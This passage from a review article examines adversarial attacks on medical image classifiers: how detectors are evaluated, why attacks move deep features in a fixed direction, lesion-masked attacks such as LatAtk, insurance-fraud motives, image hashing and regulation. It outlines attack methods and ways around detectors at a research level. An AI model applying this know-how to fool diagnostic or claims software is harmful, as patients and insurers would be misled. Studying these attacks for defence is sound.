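But they trained and tested these detectors on the same underlying images, using both parts of the test set each time. The untouched half of the test was therefore identical to the untouched half of the training data, and each altered image was a near copy of one the detector had already seen. A random forest can score almost perfectly in such a test by memorising its training images. The results themselves point that way, since the detectors did better here on unfamiliar attacks than the detectors in the main experiment did on familiar ones. (The text says that the test used quantized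 deep features, while the table of results names the unquantized ones. The main experiment had lower scores than 100% for both.)

Results are less perfect but more believable when a detector is trained and tested on separate images. On CIFAR-10, Ma, Li and colleagues trained a LID detector on FGSM and got AUCs of 82.30% and 91.61% on the two versions of BIM and 93.32% on a Carlini–Wagner attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also uses separate images, reports strong transfer from PGD to four other attacks on natural images.

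Detection may depend more on which network the attacker uses to prepare the images than on the choice of attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found that LID was ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the altered images came from a different model. The medical evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues tested BIM on retinal photographs, assuming the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its weights. Kernel density scored 98.7% and LID 99.5% with ResNet-50, but only 72.3% and 81.5% with VGG-16.

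### Attention away from the lesion

Ma and colleagues attributed the high scores to the parts of an image the network relies on. They used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of an image that most support a given answer. In their medical examples, the attack moved the marked region from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, it moved the region only from the ear to the face. They also found that late layers respond to a small area of a medical image but a large area of a natural one, and argued that a slight distortion stands out more in medical images because the pattern of responses is simpler.

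This shift in attention fits the detection results, but the evidence is only a handful of pictures. A Grad-CAM map also depends on which diagnosis it is drawn for. If Ma and colleagues drew each map for the network's current diagnosis, the highlighted region could have moved simply because the diagnosis had changed. The best detectors use 128 numbers that contain no explicit map of the image, so a shift in attention does not by itself explain why those numbers become so unusual.

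### A push in one direction

Yao and colleagues found a more direct explanation in the last step of the network. They set out the full derivation in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023). In a two-class network, each logit is a weighted sum of the deep features. Suppose that feature fᵢ has weight aᵢ in the "healthy" logit and bᵢ in the "diseased" logit, and that an attacker wants the answer "healthy". The attack lowers the loss ℓ = −log p(healthy). Raising the healthy logit changes this loss at a rate of −p(diseased), and raising the diseased logit changes it at a rate of +p(diseased). The gradient for each feature is therefore

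∂ℓ/∂fᵢ = p(diseased) × (bᵢ − aᵢ)

The probability changes during the attack but stays positive, and the weights are fixed, so the gradient for each feature keeps the same sign at every step.

For example, suppose bᵢ − aᵢ is −0.5 for one feature and +0.3 for another. When the network assigns disease a probability of 88%, the gradients are −0.44 and +0.26. When the attack has reduced that probability to 10%, they are −0.05 and +0.03. Both gradients have shrunk, but their signs and their 5-to-3 ratio are unchanged, so the attack keeps raising the first feature and lowering the second.

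The attack continues after the diagnosis has changed. If the diseased logit leads by 2 at the start, the attack only has to close that gap to change the diagnosis. If it continues until the healthy logit leads by 18, it has shifted the gap by 20 and moved the features ten times as far along the same line as it needed to. Perhaps few genuine images of healthy patients produce such a large lead, so the altered image ends up far from both classes.

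The derivation also suggests why detectors transfer between attacks. FGSM, BIM and PGD all use this loss, and the CW loss is simply the gap between the logits, which gives the same direction. An attacker changes pixels and not features, however, so the actual movement also depends on the earlier layers. Yao and colleagues therefore checked it on retinal photographs and found that the features moved in similar directions from step to step and from attack to attack. (The 2020 version has the right formula, but its commentary reverses which features rise. The 2023 version corrects this.)

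The argument applies to any two-class network, medical or not, but only partly to networks with more classes. In those networks, an attack is certain to keep increasing a feature only if that feature's weight is highest for the target class. Ma and colleagues compared two-class medical networks with natural-image networks that had ten or more classes, so the number of classes could explain some of the difference in detectability.

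Yao and colleagues ran a stress test to compare retinal photographs with the everyday images in CIFAR-10. They used BIM with a limit of 1/256 to push the average activity of a chosen layer as high or as low as possible, regardless of the diagnosis. In layer 48 of a ResNet-50, the average rose more than fivefold for retinal photographs, from 0.375 to 2.048, but only 39% for CIFAR-10, from 0.190 to 0.264. In layer 36, it rose 77% for retinal photographs and 18% for CIFAR-10.

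CIFAR-10 photographs are much smaller than retinal ones, which may have given the attack fewer pixels to work with. But the 2023 version added chest X-rays and the larger photographs of ImageNet, and the medical features still moved more. Together with the fixed direction, this larger movement explains the high detection scores better than the attention maps do. However, *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (2020) points out that some altered images lie very close to untouched ones, which makes them hard to detect as outliers.

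### Smaller changes and better-informed attackers

The main limit of the detection results is that the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. Later adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence, sharply reduced detection.

Even attacks that aren't designed to evade a detector can be hard to catch if they are small enough. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*. Two were full neural networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, trained to tell altered images from untouched ones. The other three applied simpler classifiers to features from a DenseNet-121. BIM was the only attack used to train the detectors. The table shows their accuracy on new BIM images at two perturbation sizes, about one and two grey levels if pixel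 values run from 0 to 1. Half the test images were untouched, so guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy (%), ε = 0.004 / 0.008 | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 85.8 / 88.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 91.7 |
| Logistic regression | 87.6 / 92.3 | 69.8 / 83.0 | 87.0 / 95.3 |
| Random forest | 81.2 / 89.1 | 61.7 / 75.9 | 70.9 / 97.9 |
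| Support vector machine | 86.9 / 91.4 | 68.7 / 80.6 | 81.3 / 84.1 |

The random forest did far worse than the one in Ma and colleagues' study, probably in part because it used features from a separate network. Based on their derivation, Yao and colleagues predict strange values in the late features of the network under attack, but these may not appear in another network.

Joel and colleagues were somewhat reassured that smaller attacks also do less damage. But in the 2021 study by Joel, Umrao and colleagues, PGD at ε = 0.002, half the smallest size in the table, had already cut accuracy to about 25% on the same three kinds of scan.

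They also measured how much a detector helps the diagnosis. On an equal mix of untouched and BIM-altered images, the cancer classifiers were right about half the time. Removing the images that the ResNet detector flagged raised accuracy to 75.63% on CT, 76.43% on mammograms and 74.07% on MRI, with wrongly removed images counted as errors. Adversarial training alone gave 75.76%, 66.61% and 87.88%, respectively. Using both methods gave the best result only on CT, with 77.59%.

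Few medical detectors have been tested against an attacker who knows about them. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) built one to withstand such attackers. It compresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some fine detail, and then inspects the network's early layers as well as its late ones. In their stress test, an attack raised the average activity of the next-to-last layer by 481% but that of the first layer by only 7%, so early layers are harder to manipulate. The detector's AUC against adaptive attacks was between 98.7% and 100%. Yao and Zhou had helped design one of those attacks, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

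Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Their detector adds a little random noise to an image and checks whether the diagnosis changes. The noise barely affects the diagnosis for most untouched images, but it disrupts the precise pattern of an attack and tends to restore the original diagnosis. Across three networks and three kinds of medical image, the method caught 94.8% of attacks on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of untouched images.

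Those figures leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included them, detection on chest X-rays fell to 86.1% with one of the networks. This is a minor weakness, because missing a failed attack does little harm. A more serious one is that they claim an "inability to craft an adaptive attack" against the method without having tried to make one. They argue that an attack that survives noise would be difficult to make, but they tested only FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. None of these attacks takes the detector into account. By contrast, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* includes a test against attacks that do.

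### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector that performs as well in a hospital as in these studies could produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 has been attacked, and that a detector catches 99% of attacked images and wrongly flags 1% of untouched ones. Among 10,000 images, it would flag about 1 attacked image and 100 untouched ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real. With Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's average rates of 94.8% and 3.0%, about 1 alarm in 320 would be real.

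AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 untouched image in 10,000. A hospital would need to run about 30,000 untouched images through the detector without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it meets that standard. The largest set of images that Ma and colleagues held out to test a detector had 2,129 images before the discards.

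## How the paper is cited and what it means for clinical use

By June 2026, other researchers had cited Ma and colleagues' paper at least 304 times, according to Rankless' *Xingjun Ma*, a profile page based on the open database OpenAlex. The true total is probably higher, because Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, which leaves out many recent papers. Rankless lists 176 citations for Ma's 2018 paper on LID.

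### What later authors took from it

Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) used the paper as the starting point for *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease classifiers. They correctly report that the medical images needed smaller changes than natural ones, but they garble the explanation. Ma and colleagues argued that networks can be "overparameterized" for medical tasks, which gives them a sharp loss landscape. In the review, networks "can be reparameterised", which leads to "a severe loss of landscape". Neither phrase makes sense here, so a reader of the review would not learn that the proposed cause was surplus weights. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski also write that medical images "typically" have complex textures, while Ma and colleagues wrote only that some do.

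Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, are more accurate. They report both of the main findings correctly, along with Ma and colleagues' explanation that the attacks are easy to detect because they disturb wide areas outside the lesion. (They do describe the classifiers as state-of-the-art, which is generous to the weak X-ray model.)

Li and colleagues then built an attack around that explanation. Ma and colleagues had suggested that future attacks might exploit the diseased part of an image to produce deep features that look normal. LatAtk uses one network to outline the lesion and another to generate the changes, and it discards any change outside the outline:

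x′ = x + M · G(x)

G(x) is the generated change, and M is 1 inside the lesion and 0 elsewhere. Training rewards the generator for disrupting the features that most support the correct diagnosis, and penalises it for altering fine texture.

Keeping the changes inside the lesion and preserving texture should make them harder to see, but may not hide them from a detector. Yao and colleagues derived a fixed push for two-class networks that does not depend on where the altered pixels are, so an attack confined to the lesion could still leave the same trace.

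*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) cites Ma and colleagues for two claims that Ma's study did not test. One is that an attack on a multi-label classifier, which can report several diseases per image, has to overcome several decision thresholds at once. Every X-ray Ma and colleagues used had a single label, and even their three-class and four-class networks assigned each image exactly one class.

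The paper is also cited for the claim that small changes cause clinically significant errors "across radiology, pathology, and ophthalmology". Ma and colleagues mention pathology only as background, and their third task used skin photographs. Attacks on pathology images do work, but the right evidence to cite for this is Bortsova and colleagues' lymph node experiments. Whether an error is clinically significant also depends on what happens to the patient afterwards, which Ma and colleagues did not measure.

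### Who would want to alter an image?

The best-known argument that someone might use such attacks comes from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a policy article in *Science*. Several of them had also worked on the attack experiments that Ma and colleagues followed. The article focuses mainly on financial motives. American insurers process billions of medical claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to look for fraud, while clinics and hospitals want their claims approved.

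Some providers already tailor the claims they submit to insurers. In "upcoding", a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one it performed. Other practices are less clearly wrong. Finlayson and colleagues report that the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended billing for the specific diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get the claim approved.

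Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if a melanoma classifier labels its photograph malignant. A dishonest clinic might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could send the real photograph with an invisible alteration.

They give other examples with more mixed motives. A doctor certain that a patient needs an opioid might add phrases to the record that lower the risk score an insurer's software calculates. A company testing a drug might alter only the scans taken after treatment, so that an algorithm measures an improvement.

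According to Finlayson and colleagues, nobody had found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care as of March 2019. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where two of them worked, likewise wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact in practice. Bortsova and colleagues also described fraud using adversarial images as something that could happen in the future.

The article's lead author, Finlayson (2019), was even more cautious in the accompanying *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*. Finlayson called attacks on imaging systems explicitly hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. Asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" and named problems such as a change in the patient population as bigger concerns. Finlayson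 also thought it unlikely that anyone would use the attacks to hurt patients, since people had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

Finlayson expected doctors to be more comfortable with subtler methods than with sending in fraudulent images. They could rotate a photograph, or take several and submit the one most likely to win approval. A dermatologist can legitimately hold the camera at any angle, so this kind of manipulation is hard to prove.

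Ma and colleagues' experiments reveal little about that risk. Rotating a photograph can change individual pixel values far more than the largest ε they tested, and choosing the most favourable of several genuine photographs changes no pixels. Their detectors were trained to recognise traces of gradient-based attacks, which an unaltered photograph doesn't contain.

### When a doctor also reads the image

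Ma and colleagues expected the attacks to have very limited effect on diagnosis when medical experts are involved. The changes are invisible, so a doctor looking at an altered scan of a collapsed lung still sees a collapsed lung. They said it was unclear whether a physical alteration could fool both the software and the doctor. The stickers and patches that had worked on traffic signs and other objects were obvious to people.

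Curl and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from the fact that the changes are invisible: a radiologist or pathologist reviewing the image might not notice the tampering. Both points can be true, because the doctor can still see the disease but has no warning that the software's answer is false. The outcome therefore depends on how the doctor uses that answer.

A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's result provides an independent check on it. That check is weaker if the software's results determine which scans the radiologist reads first, or if the radiologist spends less time on scans labelled "healthy". There is no such check when no doctor reads the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first autonomous diagnostic AI system in 2018, so Ma and colleagues' reassurance did not apply to every medical classifier even when they wrote it.

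A doctor's disagreement with the software is also less informative when the case is unclear. Finlayson and colleagues point out that often no individual doctor can be sure whether a photographed mole is benign or cancerous. An attacker could alter only the borderline images, leaving a reviewer with no clear error to find.

An attacker could mislead the doctor as well as the classifier by painting signs of disease into a healthy scan or removing them from a diseased one, instead of adding invisible noise. Bortsova and colleagues thought this less likely than an adversarial attack, because realistic changes were hard to make and could require large sets of training images. Image generators have improved much since then, so that judgement may be out of date. We can learn little about such images from Ma and colleagues' results, because a classifier that reports a convincingly painted tumour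 is reading the altered picture correctly.

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Curl and colleagues showed their altered images to doctors, so both groups were predicting what a doctor would notice or do.

### Two questions for developers

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that anyone developing a medical image system for clinical use consider whether its users might have a motive, financial or otherwise, to manipulate its output, and whether they could manipulate its input undetected. If both are true, the developer should take active measures against attacks, especially if the system has a large influence on clinical or financial decisions.

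Suppose a hospital uses software to flag possible collapsed lungs for a radiologist, who then writes the report. The radiologist has little reason to deceive the software, because if they wanted a false diagnosis in the report, they could simply write one. There is therefore usually no motive for an attack, although there could be if a positive result from the software helped the hospital justify extra paid scans.

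The two questions cover only users, so outsiders are a separate problem. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, where anyone could view them without hacking tools. Replacing a scan before the software reads it would require more access than that, but the finding suggests that many hospitals protect their images poorly.

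In the hypothetical case of an insurer that approves mole removals automatically, the clinic clearly has both a motive and an opportunity to alter the image. It gains money from a "malignant" result, and it controls the image file until it submits it.

The clinic would probably have to attack through a substitute model, which works less reliably, but it would also learn from each approval and refusal. Bortsova and colleagues did not study attacks that use such feedback, so their black-box results may understate what a clinic with thousands of claims could do.

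For systems at risk, Bortsova and colleagues recommend combining several defences, since each is only partly effective. They also advise developers to keep the system's architecture and training data confidential to make it harder to imitate. They would still publish how the system was evaluated, so that others can judge whether it is safe.

They also suggest avoiding standard components, including networks already trained on ImageNet, if performance does not fall much as a result. Their own results show how much it can fall. In one experiment, they trained the target network on only a tenth of the usual images and attacked it using a substitute with the same architecture but different training images.

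| AUC before attack / under attack | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.88 / 0.13 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| Lymph node | 0.79 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 |

The retinal classifier with random starting weights barely changed under attack, but it was not much better than guessing even without one. A hospital would gain nothing by choosing it over the pre-trained classifier unless attacks were common. For lymph nodes, random starting weights did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images and gave slightly better results under attack. The advice to use random starting weights is therefore sensible for some tasks but harmful for others, so a developer would have to test both versions.

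### Fingerprints and regulation

Finlayson and colleagues propose a defence that does not depend on the classifier. When a camera or scanner captures an image, it would calculate a hash, a short code derived from every value in the file, and store it securely. Changing even one pixel value changes the hash. An investigator could recalculate the hash from the image that reached the classifier and compare it with the stored one.

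A hash would expose every alteration that Ma and colleagues tested, however small, if it was made after capture. It would also avoid most of the false alarms that make statistical detectors impractical when attacks are rare. Legitimate processing, such as compression, would also change the hash, so a hospital would have to keep the original file or record each step.

Checking an image against a stored hash would not catch anything done before capture. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe a hypothetical ophthalmologist who places an adversarial pattern on the camera lens so that the software labels every eye as diseased. The hash would match because the camera did record that image. It would also match for a photograph taken at a carefully chosen angle.

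It is less clear whether regulators should require such measures early. Finlayson and colleagues compared the question with the early internet, whose designers often left problems for users to solve later. Hospital software is notoriously hard to update, so acting early could make medical systems safer before they become difficult to change. But it could also commit regulators to defences against the wrong attacks. Finlayson and colleagues opposed withholding vulnerable algorithms until robust ones were available, because those were not imminent and patients could benefit from the existing ones. They preferred modest steps, such as adding protections against tampering to existing rules for clinical laboratories.

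Lawmakers and regulators have since named the threat. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" and to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that may not cover a clinic submitting its own photographs. In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists altered inputs that deceive a model among the cybersecurity threats for developers to consider. But the FDA regulates medical devices, and an insurer's software for approving payments may not count as one. That software could therefore receive less scrutiny than a tool that assists radiologists, even though attackers have the clearest motive to target it.

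### From ResNet-50 to newer models

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Vision-language models combine an image network, often a transformer, with a language model, so a user can ask about a scan and receive a written answer.

The attack method should also work on transformers and vision-language models, because anyone with a model's weights can calculate the gradients it needs. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski cite research on natural images in which white-box attacks worked as well on vision transformers as on older networks. In 2023 they knew of no published attacks on vision transformers that classify medical images.

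Curl and colleagues later attacked three vision transformers and four older networks, including ResNet-50, with images from four medical datasets. Attacks prepared on one transformer succeeded on the others 91.1% to 93.4% of the time on average, compared with about 72% to 82% between different older networks. On their face, these figures suggest that newer models are easier to attack without access to their weights.

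However, Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without further training on medical images. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the network misclassified the altered image. A network that has never learned the diagnoses will get most images wrong without any attack. Random guessing among the nine classes of their pathology dataset, for example, would be wrong 89% of the time.

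Another of Curl and colleagues' results supports the same conclusion. When they raised ε from 2/255 to 32/255, the average success rate of white-box attacks on the older networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. In Ma and colleagues' study, where the networks had learned the diagnoses, accuracy fell steeply as ε grew. Curl and colleagues conclude that the size of a change has little to do with whether an attack succeeds, but a network that was mostly wrong before any attack would produce the same nearly constant success rate. Their success rates are therefore poor evidence about trained medical transformers.

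Ma and colleagues' numbers are also a poor guide to vision-language models. Changing a written report in a particular way could need a larger or smaller ε than reversing a choice between two diagnoses. The detection results are even less likely to apply. Yao and colleagues' explanation for them holds fully only for two-class networks, whereas a model that writes text selects each word from thousands, which gives an attacker many more directions to choose from.
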